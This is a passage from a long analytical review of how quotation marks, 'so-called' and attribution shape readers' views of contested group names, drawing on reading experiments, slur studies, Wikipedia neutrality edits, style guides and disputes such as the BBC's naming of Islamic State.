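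For a cautious writer, this delay matters more than the help with irony. Someone who puts "Varo" in quotation marks to avoid taking sides usually doesn't mean to be ironic. If readers treat the marks as they did in the lottery story, they will pause and look for a reason, and the most likely one is that the men aren't really Varo. The delay at the marks fits the idea that readers notice something unusual, though the two extra characters may account for part of it. The marks helped readers with irony only at the end of the sentence, which fits accounts like Gutzmann and Stei's, in which readers infer what the marks are for from the surrounding text.

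It is uncertain how far this carries over to names. "Generous" has an opposite, and readers could tell from the story which was true. They can't tell from a short item about an arrest whether the men are Varo, or whether a Varo people exists, so they may never work out why the quotation marks are there. Reading times also don't measure offence. A Tek official and a Varo teacher could read "Varo" at the same speed and object to it for opposite reasons.

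An earlier German experiment, which recorded the electrical activity of readers' brains, suggests that quotation marks can also lose their effect through overuse. They didn't help people recognise irony when they also appeared around words meant literally, and they had an effect only after the experimenter removed those literal sentences. The comparison is weak evidence, because the second version was unbalanced, with quotation marks always meaning irony. Still, readers of a newspaper that puts every disputed word in quotation marks may well stop learning anything from them.

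Radio has a similar problem. When German speakers read aloud a sentence about monks who wear "the so-called 'robe'", they pronounced the noun with longer syllables, higher pitch or more volume than when the script had no quotation marks around it, even though the marks only introduced the word. A newsreader might likewise stress "Varo" just to introduce the name, but these recordings don't show whether listeners would hear the stress as an introduction or as doubt.

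### Whether repeating a label makes the writer responsible for it

Writers who attribute a name rely on readers to hold someone else responsible for it. The best evidence on whether readers do so comes from slurs, which also name groups, though everyone who knows the language recognises them as hostile. Kirk-Giannini expected listeners to blame the original speaker rather than the person reporting the words. Some philosophers instead think that a slur is a forbidden word and that anyone who utters it commits the offence, even when repeating what someone else said.

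Tenchini (2021), in *Words in Motion*, describes a questionnaire in which 121 Italian students judged an Italian slur for gay men. When Ann said it of Paul, 84 per cent found her offensive or very offensive. When John reported that Ann had said it, 34 per cent thought the same of John, and a third didn't find him offensive at all. Asked which of the two was more offensive, 66 per cent chose Ann, 4 per cent chose John, and 29 per cent said that both were offensive. So the students blamed John much less for reporting the slur than they blamed Ann for using it, but many still found him offensive.

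The students saw John's sentence in writing, with no tone of voice, context or sign of disapproval, so they couldn't know whether he was shocked by Ann's remark or enjoyed repeating it. Readers of a news report usually have more clues. Tenchini thinks that when such clues are missing, the judgement depends largely on the sensitivity of the person making it.

Carrus and Panzeri (2016), in *Slurs and Negation*, covered more words. They had 132 Italian students rate eight slurs, including words for Germans, Chinese people and southern Italians, from 1 ("not at all offensive") to 7. On their own, the slurs averaged 4.61, and neutral terms for the same groups averaged 1.73. The students then rated people who used the slurs in sentences. A person who used the slur to ask whether Leo belonged to the group scored 4.49, and a person who used it in an "if" clause scored 4.34, both hardly less than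 the slur on its own. A person who reported that Gianni had called Leo by the slur scored 3.83.

The drop is real but modest, and more than half of the gap between a neutral word and a bare slur remains. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first ratings were of words and the later ones of people who said them. However, the reported slur also scored lower than the slur in a question or an "if" clause, and in all three cases the students were judging a speaker.

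Two further papers reach the same result with other Italian participants. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, found that a report of the form "Y said that X is a P" makes a slur less offensive but not harmless. To their surprise, although slurs on their own seemed worse than ordinary insults, "Peter is a" followed by a slur seemed less offensive than the same sentence with an insult. Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio (2018), in *That's what he said*, explain this by saying that a slur describes someone as well as abusing him, whereas "jerk" only abuses.

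If that explanation is right, it should apply even more to contested names, because they are used mainly to describe people. Readers may forgive "Qadiani" in a quotation from the Pakistani penal code, but they have less reason to do so in the reporter's own sentences, where "Ahmadi" would give the same information.

Quotation marks may make a reported slur less offensive than attribution alone does. *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023) compared a plain statement with three ways of reporting it: direct speech (X said: "Y is an S"), indirect speech (X said that Y is an S), and mixed quotation, which puts only the label in quotation marks (X said that Y is "an S"). All three made the slur less offensive, but none removed the offence. Indirect speech was more offensive than direct speech for slurs, but not for insults. The researchers hypothesise that people use quotation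 marks to signal that they want no part in hate speech, so a reporter who leaves them out seems less distant from the slur.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing scare quotes around the name of a group, and the marks seem to protect the writer. In the lottery story they made readers suspect irony. The two results are compatible. Readers who take the marks as rejecting a slur will think better of the writer, but if the word is a people's own name for itself, rejecting it is offensive. A writer can therefore put "Qadiani" in quotation marks with some confidence that Ahmadi readers will approve, but cannot assume the same approval for "Varo".

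The hypothesis about quotation marks needs some caution, because direct and indirect speech differ in grammar as well as punctuation. Direct speech repeats the first speaker's whole sentence, while in indirect speech the reporter rephrases it and could have picked a milder word. That alone might explain why people blame the reporter more for indirect speech.

These results don't show how members of a named group react, because the averages pool all the students, most of whom presumably had no personal stake in a word for Germans or southern Italians. The reactions of insiders and outsiders probably differ more for contested names than for slurs, since an outsider may not know that anyone objects to the name.

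### Which part of a label people reject

"So-called Varo men" may cast doubt on whether the men are Varo or on the name "Varo" itself. Carrus and Panzeri's study is also relevant to how readers understand the phrase, because denying a slur is ambiguous in a similar way. "Leo is not a" followed by a slur for gay men may mean that Leo isn't gay, or that nobody should use that word for him.

The students rated such denials the least offensive of all the sentences with slurs, at 3.05. This surprised Carrus and Panzeri, because most theories predict that a slur insults the group just as much when a speaker denies that it applies. They suspected that the students had taken the denial as a protest against the word, and tested this by asking 100 other students to complete such sentences. Some wrote that Leo has a girlfriend, which denies that he is gay. Others wrote that he is homosexual, or that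 they don't like such expressions, which rejects only the word.

A third of the completions rejected the word without disputing that Leo belonged to the group. The share ranged from 22 per cent for the slur for southern Italians and 23 per cent for the one for Germans to 49 per cent for the one for Chinese people. It tended to be higher for the words that the first group of students had found more offensive.

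People interpreted the same denial differently, depending on how bad they thought the word was. This suggests that readers who see nothing wrong with the word "Varo", and so have little reason to think the writer objects to it, would more often take "so-called" in a more damaging way, as doubt about whether the men are Varo or whether the Varo are a people. The prediction is only an analogy, however. "Not" is an outright denial, while "so-called" is at most a hint of one, and Carrus and Panzeri describe their own figures as preliminary.

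### Whether readers notice attribution at all

Attribution adds words, and some readers will pass over them. Two American experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested how much people notice them. Participants read a news article about a 17-year-old pilot's record solo flight, with the same tag on every quotation: "said", "told the reporter" or "told me". The first experiment had 139 students from journalism and mass communication courses, and the second had 250 adults recruited online.

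After reading an article with eight of these tags, participants picked the one they had seen from a list of three. Only 53 per cent of the students and 52 per cent of the other adults chose correctly, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Most of those who had seen "said" were right (70 and 75 per cent), but some may just have assumed that a news article would use it. Among the adults who had seen "told me", 33 per cent were right, no better than guessing.

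The journalism students did think less of the "told me" version. They rated it lower on six measures, including quality and credibility, and several called the style unprofessional. The other adults showed no difference on any measure. Their average credibility ratings were 5.11 out of 7 with "said", 5.02 with "told the reporter" and 5.17 with "told me". People who have learned a newsroom's conventions seem to react to departures from them that the general public overlooks, although the students were also much younger on average.

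Ordinary readers may therefore miss the differences an editor notices between "self-styled", "self-described" and "who call themselves". But the pilot's story was cheerful and nobody disputed it, and some participants said the style would matter more to them in a serious article. The tags all identified the speaker of a quotation, and none implied anything about whether the speaker was right. A Varo reader checking how a newspaper describes her people would surely read more closely than someone paid to read about a teenage pilot.

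Readers who notice an attribution may take it as a recommendation. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed messages containing true or false news to 2,580 British WhatsApp users. Some messages named BBC News as the source and others named no source. People found the messages significantly more credible when the BBC was named.

Writers generally attribute a contested name to keep their distance from it. But readers also learn from "whom the state registers as Eastern Tek" that an official body supports that name, while "who call themselves Varo" cites only the people themselves. A foreign reader with no opinion on the matter could easily conclude that Eastern Tek is the correct name and Varo a local habit. The WhatsApp experiment can't show that this happens, because it concerned news, not names, and because many British people trust the BBC,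 whereas the state is a party to the Varo dispute. A reader who distrusts that state might draw the opposite conclusion from the same clause.

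## Published text and editors' rules

Experimenters choose the sentences their participants read. Collections of published text show how writers use "so-called" and quotation marks outside experiments, and editors' rules show which of those uses editors try to prevent. Both kinds of evidence are about writers, so they can add to the experiments on readers but can't replace them.

### "So-called" in collected text

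English has several adjectives that let a writer use a description without endorsing it, including "so-called", "alleged" and "purported". A 2007 linguistic study compared them and found that "so-called" has become the one people use most often to dismiss what follows. This is partly because the word is very common and isn't strongly tied to one kind of writing or to particular neighbouring words. A reader who knows "alleged" from crime reports will assume that a court hasn't decided yet. "So-called" doesn't suggest a standard reason for the writer's doubt, so the reader has to work one out.

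The same study sorted 88 internet examples of the pattern "Mister so-called X" and related their different uses to subjectification, in which a word comes to express the speaker's attitude. These examples can't show how often "so-called" is dismissive elsewhere, because hardly anyone would put it after "Mister" just to introduce a name. The comparison with "alleged" and "purported" is more useful to an editor, but it doesn't supply a substitute for "so-called", since "twelve alleged Varo men" would make being Varo sound like an offence.

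Härtl argues that a familiar noun makes the dismissive reading of "so-called" more likely. Härtl reports that a German corpus study, Sabine Schrader's 2017 final thesis at the University of Kassel, supports the link between a noun's frequency and how "so-called" is read. Härtl gives no figures from the study, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

Härtl also did a corpus count of the quotation marks that writers add after *sogenannt*. It compared five German adjective-noun phrases, such as *roter Faden* ("red thread"), with five compounds, such as *Schwarzlicht* ("blacklight"), and balanced the two sets for frequency. Writers used *sogenannt* before the phrases 173 times and before the compounds 58 times. They put quotation marks around the phrases significantly more often, and capital letters didn't remove the difference. Härtl argues that a phrase looks like an ordinary description,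 so writers do more to signal that it is a name.

By the same reasoning, "Islamic State" should appear in quotation marks more often than "Varo", for a reason unrelated to politics. Anyone who counts a newspaper's quotation marks to prove that it is biased against a group would have to allow for this. However, this is a large extrapolation from ten German terms, none of which names a group of people.

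### Quotation marks in news reports

In *The Function of Scare Quotes in Hard News*, Nádraská (2022) examined 175 reports of recent events (about 80,000 words) published in 2010 and 2011 in the British newspapers *The Times*, *The Independent*, *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*. Nádraská set aside fully quoted speech and classified every other use of quotation marks.

| What the quotation marks did | Number | Share |
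|---|---|---|
| Reported some of a speaker's words | 336 | 67% |
| Reported a speaker's words and added the journalist's attitude | 56 | 11% |
| Marked the journalist's own wording | 36 | 7% |
| Unclear | 70 | 14% |

Nádraská counts the second and third rows as scare quotes, 92 in all, about one for every two reports. A stricter definition, which excludes quotation marks around anyone's actual words, leaves only 36, and most of those were harmless. About three-quarters of them marked a special meaning, as in "high-threat operator", a bomb-disposal soldier's job title, or plankton that "blooms" in spring. Another 16 per cent marked a change of style, usually towards informality. In 23 of the 36 cases, the journalist gave some background or explanation nearby.

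Journalists expressed criticism mostly through real quotations. One newspaper reported that leaked files identified Afghan informants, then quoted Julian Assange's claim that WikiLeaks had a "harm-minimisation policy". The journalist didn't comment, but the facts in the headline made the claim look unconvincing. Journalists' attitude to the words they quoted was usually negative, with occasional exceptions, such as a report that physicists had won a Nobel Prize after "mucking about in the lab".

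An editor therefore can't defend quotation marks around "Varo" just by proving that somebody used the word.

In one of Nádraská's examples, a report on a Taliban statement put "invading enemy" in quotation marks and explained that this was one of the Taliban's terms for the US-led NATO forces. The attribution is complete, since readers learn who uses the label and for whom. But the journalist's own name for the forces appears without quotation marks, and according to Nádraská, a negative attitude comes from the contrast between the two. Attributing only "Varo" in the arrest report would create the same contrast.

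Quotation marks can also be part of a longer political argument. Nádraská cites McDonald's 2008 study of how newspapers in mainland China write about Taiwan. McDonald treats scare quotes as warning signs and as a way to repeatedly assert symbolic control.

The 70 unclear cases may be the most relevant to a cautious writer. In some, Nádraská couldn't tell whose words the marks enclosed. In others, whether the journalist was expressing an attitude depended only on the reader's own position. Even with the full article, a linguist was unsure about one case in seven, and *twelve "Varo" men* would probably have been unclear too. The exact shares deserve little weight, because Nádraská describes the study as small and qualitative, and the classifications are an analyst's interpretation of the text. The study doesn't show how many newspaper readers noticed an attitude in any of the 498 cases.

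### What Wikipedia editors remove

Wikipedia offers a more direct record of editorial judgement. Its "neutral point of view" policy requires articles to represent all significant published views fairly. The site also keeps every earlier version of each article, so researchers can compare a sentence before and after an editor changed it on grounds of neutrality. Few have done so carefully, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), partly because the work requires detailed knowledge of how Wikipedia operates.

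Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected 7,464 articles that editors had challenged as not neutral, and selected the changes whose comments mentioned the neutrality policy. They classified 100 of these by hand. The largest group, 38 changes, involved one-sided terms. For example, one editor changed Colombian "terrorist groups" to "paramilitary groups", and another changed "pro-life" to "anti-abortion". Eleven involved verbs such as "claimed", which casts doubt on a statement; one editor replaced it with "stated". Only four involved hedges, here meaning words like "may" and "possibly", and editors sometimes added these to make a sentence more neutral.

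*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) presents a much larger collection, with about 181,000 pairs of sentences from before and after corrections that editors made between 2004 and 2019. In a hand-checked sample of 500 pairs, 58 per cent involved subjective or one-sided wording, and 25 per cent involved wording that affects how believable a claim seems. "So-called" could belong to either group, since it casts doubt on a description and can also express contempt.

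Neither paper gives a count for "so-called" or "self-proclaimed", so it is unknown how often Wikipedia's editors remove them for neutrality. Recasens and colleagues compiled a list of 654 words that editors had removed or replaced in at least two articles, but the few examples they print are words such as "abortion", "same-sex" and "nationalist". Both teams released their data, and searching it for the two expressions would be simple.

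The same search would miss most removals of scare quotes, because both teams kept a change only if turning one version into the other took at least four single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. Deleting "so-called" and the space after it takes ten deletions, but deleting the quotation marks around "Varo" takes two.

Pryzant and colleagues also excluded changes to punctuation, changes that added references, and changes in which more than half of the words were proper nouns. These filters make sense for a general study of biased language, but they would tend to exclude edits that replaced "Eastern Tek" with "Varo" or added a footnote on who uses which name. A low count of such edits in this collection would therefore be weak evidence of how often naming disputes occur on Wikipedia.

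The printed examples show that editors correct some sentences by removing doubt and others by adding it. The editor who changed "claimed" to "stated" removed it. In the larger collection, another editor added it by changing "revealing" to "alleging" in a sentence about books "revealing" a vast world conspiracy. Recasens and colleagues explain that a writer can be biased either by doubting what people generally accept or by taking for granted what they don't. Whether "so-called" is biased would then depend on how well established the description after it is. This test works for a conspiracy theory but gives no clear answer when the sources disagree about whether the Varo are a people.

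Editors sometimes use attribution to avoid either endorsing or doubting a claim. One sentence in the larger collection stated as fact what a new downtown development would bring back. The corrected version adds three words to present this as something "its promoters hope" for.

### The rules side by side

Wikipedia's manual of style includes a list of "words to watch". *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a test for AI systems that write encyclopedia articles, reproduces much of it as grading criteria. The list groups "so-called" with other expressions of doubt, including "supposed", "purported" and "alleged". A separate group contains labels such as "cult", "sect", "extremist" and "terrorist". It also includes "freedom fighter", so the caution applies to admiring labels as well as hostile ones. *Mind Your POV* (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018) quotes the manual as saying that no expression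 is forbidden, but that some need care because they may introduce bias.

Three other published entries deal with the same devices for different purposes. The Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) defines scare quotes in its glossary, *Editorial terms*. Neha Karve gives more detailed advice in an online guide, *Scare Quotes: How "Scary" Are They?* The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains a standard set of tags that scholars use to label the parts of a digital text. Its *&lt;soCalled&gt;* tag marks words from which an author keeps a distance.

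| Source | Definition or advice | What it means for the Varo item |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's list, in *Wiki Live Challenge* | "So-called" expresses doubt. Make clear where the accusation comes from. | Say who doubts that the men are Varo, or that the Varo are a people. |
| CIEP | Scare quotes convey "so called". They suit nicknames, colloquialisms, special terms and irony. Avoid overusing them. | The marks are acceptable, but not on every "Varo" in the article. |
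| Karve | Never combine "so-called" with quotation marks. In formal writing, keep scare quotes for non-standard uses of a word. | Write "so-called Varo" or *"Varo"*, not both. Better still, put the name in italics once to introduce it. |
| TEI | The tag marks a word for which the author or narrator disclaims responsibility. | An encoder who saw the marks as distancing would tag "Varo". The entry doesn't advise the reporter. |

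The four entries agree that these devices separate the writer from the word, but differ over how much more the devices convey. "Disclaiming responsibility" is the weakest description, because a writer can decline to vouch for a name without thinking it wrong. TEI's example is from Dickens, who writes that keeping people at a distance was what "the knowing ones" call "nuts" to Scrooge. Dickens leaves the slang to others without denying that Scrooge enjoyed it. Wikipedia's list is at the other extreme, classing "so-called" with words that imply a claim may be false.

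CIEP and Karve both accept neutral and ironic uses of "so-called". Karve's neutral example is "so-called bearcat", which gives the animal's usual name even though it is neither a bear nor a cat. A writer who followed Karve could introduce the Varo with "so-called", but an editor who relied on Wikipedia's list would ask who was doubting them.

Sources also disagree about italics. Karve recommends them for introducing a term because they don't suggest irony. TEI gives italics, along with scare quotes, as an example of how an author disclaims a word. A reader who sees *Varo* in italics has to work out whether the writer is introducing the term or disclaiming it, but is probably less likely to perceive a sneer than with quotation marks.

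Karve objects to combining "so-called" with quotation marks because the marks are redundant, and this holds for both senses of "so-called". Published practice is less strict. One of the articles in Nádraská's collection refers to the so-called "quality" press, and the examples in the Oxford dictionary also combine the two. Härtl cites two explanations for this. Predelli observed that the meaning of "so-called" varies less across contexts than that of quotation marks, and the linguist Rita Finkbeiner suggested that writers use both to make sure readers understand them.

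Predelli's point supports adding "so-called" to quotation marks, because the word narrows down what the marks mean, but it gives no reason to add quotation marks to "so-called". In *twelve so-called "Varo" men*, however, the marks help to show whether the doubt is about the men or the name. That problem doesn't arise in Karve's example, a "so-called lawyer", because it has only one noun. Using both devices still looks more hostile than using either alone, and rewriting the sentence would usually be better than choosing between them.

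General rules like these leave individual names undecided. Large news organisations often settle those one at a time, as the BBC did for Islamic State in 2015 and the Associated Press did for the Gulf of Mexico.

### Whether writers follow the rules and readers share them

A style rule shows that some editors thought a wording risky enough to warn colleagues about it. Editors see complaints and corrections that experimenters don't, so their judgement deserves some weight. But a rule may also reflect a preference for brevity or consistency. Karve objects to using "so-called" with quotation marks mainly because one makes the other unnecessary, and removing the marks is unlikely to make the phrase less offensive to a reader.

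Writers don't necessarily follow editors' rules. Pavalanathan and colleagues compared the 40 versions of a Wikipedia article before someone added a notice that its neutrality was in dispute with the 40 versions after, for about 1,700 articles. After the notice, the share of text made up of "words to watch" began to fall, and by the fortieth version it was 5.4 per cent lower. That figure covers the whole list, including common words such as "often", and the study has no separate result for "so-called".

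Individual writers didn't change in the same way. Among 4,378 editors whose text others had corrected for neutrality, the correction had no significant effect on their later use of the listed words. Discussing it with the person who made the correction didn't help either. The articles apparently improved because other people kept cleaning them up. A newspaper that adds "so-called" to its style guide can therefore expect the word to keep appearing in reporters' copy, and will need someone to check for it.

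Recasens and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people notice the biased words that editors change. They took 230 sentences in which a Wikipedia editor had changed a single word for neutrality, and showed each to ten English speakers recruited online, who had to find the biased word. The participants were right 30 per cent of the time, and even the most popular answer matched the editor's choice in only 37 per cent of the sentences. Several found the task difficult, and one said some of the biases seemed "very slight if existent at all". In a later test by Pryzant and colleagues, with different sentences, people found the changed word 54 per cent of the time.

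A program that picked out only words on Wikipedia's own list did worse than the participants, finding the changed word in 10 per cent of the sentences. Most of what editors correct is evidently too specific to a topic for any general list to include. The participants also had most trouble with such words, particularly terms that are one-sided only in a particular dispute. One sentence described Christians who "eschew orthodox theology". The participants chose "eschew", but the editor had replaced "orthodox", which implies that the theology these Christians reject is correct.

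Contested group names are words of this kind. An outsider reading about the arrest would have no reason to question "Eastern Tek", just as the participants passed over "orthodox". The researchers had told the participants that there was bias to find, but newspaper readers get no such warning. An editor who had dealt with the dispute before would see the problem at once. An editor's rule can be justified even if most readers would never notice the wording it forbids, because those who do notice may be the people the article is about.

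## Disputes over "so-called" and quotation marks

In the summer of 2015, members of parliament, the prime minister and the head of the BBC argued in letters and interviews about how the BBC should refer to "Islamic State". Their dispute is a rare record of the complaints behind a style rule, and it shows how people with a stake in a name hear "so-called". West German newspapers and Chinese state media offer a different kind of evidence, since both put quotation marks around a rival's titles as a matter of policy.

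### The BBC and "Islamic State"

The armed group shortened its name to "Islamic State" in June 2014, when it declared a caliphate. Until then its name had ended in "Iraq and al-Sham", which some English speakers translated as "Iraq and the Levant" (ISIL) and others as "Iraq and Syria" (ISIS). The Conversation cites a report that the group dropped the place names to show it was no longer confined to one or two countries.

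That autumn, representatives of the Association of British Muslims and the Association of Muslim Lawyers, among others, wrote to Prime Minister David Cameron, saying that the group was neither Islamic nor a state and should not get the standing it sought from the name. British imams proposed "Un-Islamic State" instead, according to Global Voices (2015).

On 25 June 2015, 125 MPs led by the Conservative Rehman Chishti asked Tony Hall, the BBC's director general, to adopt "Daesh", an acronym of the group's earlier Arabic name. In their letter, which Press Gazette printed, they argued that "Islamic State", "ISIL" and "ISIS" all gave legitimacy to terrorists. They hedged the group's name twice, calling it the "so called" Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant and also putting the name in quotation marks.

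Cameron joined in a few days later, after a gunman had killed 38 people, many of them British, in the Tunisian resort of Sousse. On the BBC's *Today* programme, he said he wished the broadcaster would stop using the name "Islamic State" and predicted that many Muslim listeners would "recoil every time they hear the words". The presenter, John Humphrys, replied that it was hard to know what else to call a group that used this name for itself. In the Commons later that day, Cameron said he didn't expect the BBC to go as far as "Daesh" and suggested "ISIL" or "so-called", although the MPs had listed "ISIL" among the names that gave the group legitimacy. A BBC spokesperson answered that the broadcaster already used "so-called" to make clear that the name was the group's own.

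Hall replied to the MPs on 30 June. He said that "Daesh" was a pejorative name coined by the group's enemies, including supporters of the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, and that using it might make the BBC seem to support them. But he accepted that "Islamic State" on its own could mislead people into thinking that such a state existed, as Press Gazette's *BBC defies Cameron's plea* reports. *The BBC 'must be fair to Isis'* (Dathan, 2015) adds that Hall promised to "redouble our efforts" to use caveats such as "so called". IBTimes UK quotes a second caveat from the letter, "the Islamic State group", meant to distinguish the organisation from a recognised state. After one such mention, the BBC would usually switch to "IS" to avoid overusing the longer phrase.

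Chishti called the reply unacceptable and an excuse. Chris Grayling, the Leader of the House of Commons, objected to impartiality itself, arguing that nobody had expected the BBC to be impartial between Britain and Germany in the Second World War. He wanted the BBC to take a side, so no hedging device could have satisfied him.

Hall's description of "Daesh" was accurate. BBC News' *Isis, Isil, IS or Daesh?* explains that the acronym has no meaning as an Arabic word but sounds unpleasant and resembles a verb for trampling something underfoot. *Now we say 'the Islamic State group' instead of ISIL* (Kent, 2014) reports that residents of Mosul, an Iraqi city under the group's control, told the Associated Press that militants threatened to cut the tongue of anyone who said the word in public. The Global Coalition Against Daesh, the international coalition fighting the group, also prefers the word.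 Its *Guidelines for media reporting on Daesh* tells journalists to replace "caliphate" with "Daesh-held territory", because "caliphate" gives the group false legitimacy. Both the MPs and Hall understood that "Daesh" was hostile, but they disagreed about whether a broadcaster should be hostile to the group.

### What the BBC does now

The British government changed from "ISIL" to "Daesh" in December 2015, but the BBC did not follow. The BBC's explainer on the group's names mentions the government's change and gives the broadcaster's practice as "Islamic State group" or "self-styled Islamic State" at first and "IS" after that. The explainer does not include "so-called" in this description, but the BBC still used it in a July 2016 subheading about the murder of a French priest. "Self-styled" is hardly milder, since the Oxford dictionary labels it "disapproving".

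In *US-led coalition*, the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) lists a much later example among its sources, a BBC headline from December 2025 about a "massive" American strike "against IS in Syria". The BBC put quotation marks around "massive", presumably because it was somebody else's word, but not around "IS". The headline alone doesn't show how the article first introduced the group, but it fits the practice that Hall described in 2015 and suggests that the BBC now thinks the bare initials need no caveat.

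### A caveat and a rejection

Hall and Cameron both recommended "so-called", but to express different objections. Hall's letter was about the word "state", while Cameron thought the group was neither Islamic nor a state.

American public radio shared Hall's narrow concern. Memmott (2015), in *Why NPR says 'self-described Islamic state'*, explains that leaving out words such as "self-declared" would imply that the organisation was a state, when it was not an independent government within defined borders. *BBC*, a 2016 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, instead treated the BBC's wording as a statement about religion, accusing the broadcaster of being an apologist and insisting that the group was certainly Islamic. It was responding to David Waddell, a BBC producer who had defended the wording on Quora and had brought up what most of the world's Muslims think of the group. BBC staff, then,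 did not always limit their defence to the point that the group was not a state. Cameron and the blogger disagreed about whether the group was Islamic, but both treated "so-called" as an answer to that question.

Here, "so-called" was always more likely to be read as distancing. The BBC spokesperson's explanation, that it showed how the group referred to itself, attributed the name to one particular party, which Härtl's theory associates with distance. The audience also no longer needed to learn the name. Memmott conceded in February 2015 that most listeners would no longer be confused without the extra words, but NPR kept them, by then mainly to express a reservation.

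This makes Hall's defence better than that of an editor who protests "I only meant that it's called that". Hall admitted to a doubt and said what it was about. The weakness was that he gave the explanation in a letter to MPs, while listeners heard only "so-called".

Another objection was that the BBC was inconsistent. *What politicians say vs what people can see*, an opinion piece from the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy organisation, pointed out that the Irish Republican Army was never the army of the Irish Republic, and that the BBC had reported on three decades of its bombings without once saying "so-called IRA". The BBC could reply that few listeners would have mistaken the IRA for a regular army, whereas a group that governed cities might well sound like a state. Initials also hide the words that make the claim, so Hall's plan to change to "IS" treated the newer group much like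 the IRA. Still, the objection has some force, because a broadcaster that hedges one descriptive name and not another invites the audience to compare its opinions of the two groups.

"Islamic State group" avoids several of these problems. The Associated Press adopted it in 2014 so that its reports would not sound as if fighters belonged to an internationally recognised state. According to Poynter (2014), editors at the *New York Times* also worried that summer that "the Islamic State" might suggest a functioning state rather than one militant faction. Adding "group" classifies the organisation without using "called" or "self-", which make readers wonder what the writer is hinting at.

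| Wording | What it disputes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Nothing | Whether this is a country |
| So-called Islamic State | Something in the name | Whether the doubt is about "Islamic", "state" or both |
| The group that calls itself Islamic State | "State", mildly, by calling it a group | Whether the writer accepts "Islamic" |
| Islamic State group | "State" | Whether the writer accepts "Islamic" |
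| IS, ISIL | Nothing openly | What the letters claim |
| Daesh | The group's legitimacy | Which part of the name is false |

A supporter of the group would have rejected "group" too. The Associated Press consulted David Phillips of Columbia University, who thought "state" was the wrong term for a militia seizing territory, but added that the group was trying to set up an administration to look like more than a fighting force. Still, almost nobody in this dispute apart from the group and its followers thought it was a state, so a news organisation could present it as a fact that the group was not one.

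Adding "group" doesn't address the objection to "Islamic". That was the more painful word for the British Muslim associations, and for the Sunni cleric in Iraq who told the Associated Press that the group's savagery didn't fit the name of Islam. Egypt's highest Islamic authority wanted journalists to write "al-Qaida separatists". "Islamic State group" makes the factual point that Hall, Memmott and Kent wanted, without a sneer, but it could not satisfy people who wanted the news to reject the group's religious claim. A broadcaster that declines to judge who is a true Muslim has reason to accept that.

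These disputes are evidence about the parties, not about their audience. Cameron predicted that Muslim listeners would recoil, and Hall doubted that any listener could misunderstand what kind of organisation this was, but neither supported his claim with a survey. People who wrote letters and blog posts had already thought hard about the name and were quick to hear an opinion in "so-called" that casual listeners may not have noticed.

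### "DDR" in quotation marks

Until August 1989, the Axel Springer company's German newspapers put quotation marks around "DDR" (*Deutsche Demokratische Republik*, the German Democratic Republic, or East Germany) to show that the publisher did not accept the communist state as legitimate. The West German government had signed a treaty with East Germany in 1972, so for most of the last two decades of this practice, the marks expressed the company's view and went further than official policy.

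The front page of Die Welt (1985) from 28 August shows how routine the practice was, with the marks treated as part of the spelling. One item reports that Willy Brandt, the leader of the Social Democrats, will visit the "DDR" in September at the invitation of Erich Honecker, the head of its ruling party, and that Brandt was last in the "DDR" in 1970. The story is not ironic, and nothing else in it argues against the state.

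Initials don't always remove the need for a hedge. The BBC treats "IS" as a solution because the letters don't spell out a claim. But Springer's editors put quotation marks around the initials "DDR", which reminded readers that the letters stood for "democratic" and "republic".

The next item on that page concerns several *"DDR"-Bewohner*, "'DDR' residents", who had taken refuge in the West German embassy in Prague. The marks enclose only the state's initials, not the noun, so a reader could reject the state without doubting that these residents existed or were German. That separation isn't possible in *twelve "Varo" men*, because "Varo" both names the people and describes the men. Marks that express a political view therefore also apply to the men's identity.

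Long-time readers of *Die Welt* learned nothing about East Germany from the quotation marks, which mostly identified the newspaper. The German experiment on overused quotation marks is consistent with this, though a mark that no longer helps readers understand a sentence can still identify the publication using it. Such marks are also hard to drop. When Springer's papers stopped using them, the Berlin Wall was still standing and East Germany had more than a year left to exist, so dropping them could look like belated recognition. That would not have been possible if the papers had never used them. An editor who begins to put "Varo" in quotation marks should expect the same difficulty when the newspaper wants to stop.

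### The rule for Taiwan's institutions

China's government claims Taiwan as a province, so the names of Taiwan's national institutions are a problem for Chinese journalists. Under the official guidelines "Opinions on the correct use of Taiwan-related publicity terms" (*关于正确使用涉台宣传用语的意见*, 2016), journalists should normally avoid these names. The "Presidential Office" becomes "the office of the leader of the Taiwan authorities", and the "Legislative Yuan", Taiwan's parliament, becomes "the legislative body of the Taiwan region". In special circumstances, when journalists have no choice but to use a name directly, they must put it in quotation marks in print and add *suowei*, "so-called", on radio and television.

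Xinhua, the official news agency, has the same rule in its list of banned and restricted words, *新华社新闻信息报道中的禁用词和慎用词* (2019). The China Project's *Here are all the words Chinese state media has banned* (2017) translated an earlier version and noted that Xinhua had not published it, though enough state media staff had circulated it to make its origin fairly certain.

These editors' rule treats "so-called" as the spoken form of quotation marks. The guidelines require a journalist who has to cite one of Taiwan's laws to put "law" in quotation marks and "so-called" in front of it, a combination that Karve tells English writers never to use. The redundancy is an advantage if the purpose is to make sure that nobody misses the rejection.

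The marks are mostly used for names that claim national authority. Names of city and county governments in Taiwan, such as "Taipei City Government", generally don't need them. The names of posts in the larger parties also usually appear without them, but the smaller New Power Party must appear in quotation marks because it advocates independence. Its Chinese name, *Shidai Liliang*, means something like "the power of the era" and doesn't refer to Taiwan's status, so the marks express disapproval of the party's politics rather than correct a false description. Marks around "Varo", another name with nothing false in it, could easily be used the same way. This precedent supports a Varo reader who suspects that quotation marks around her people's name are really about self-government.

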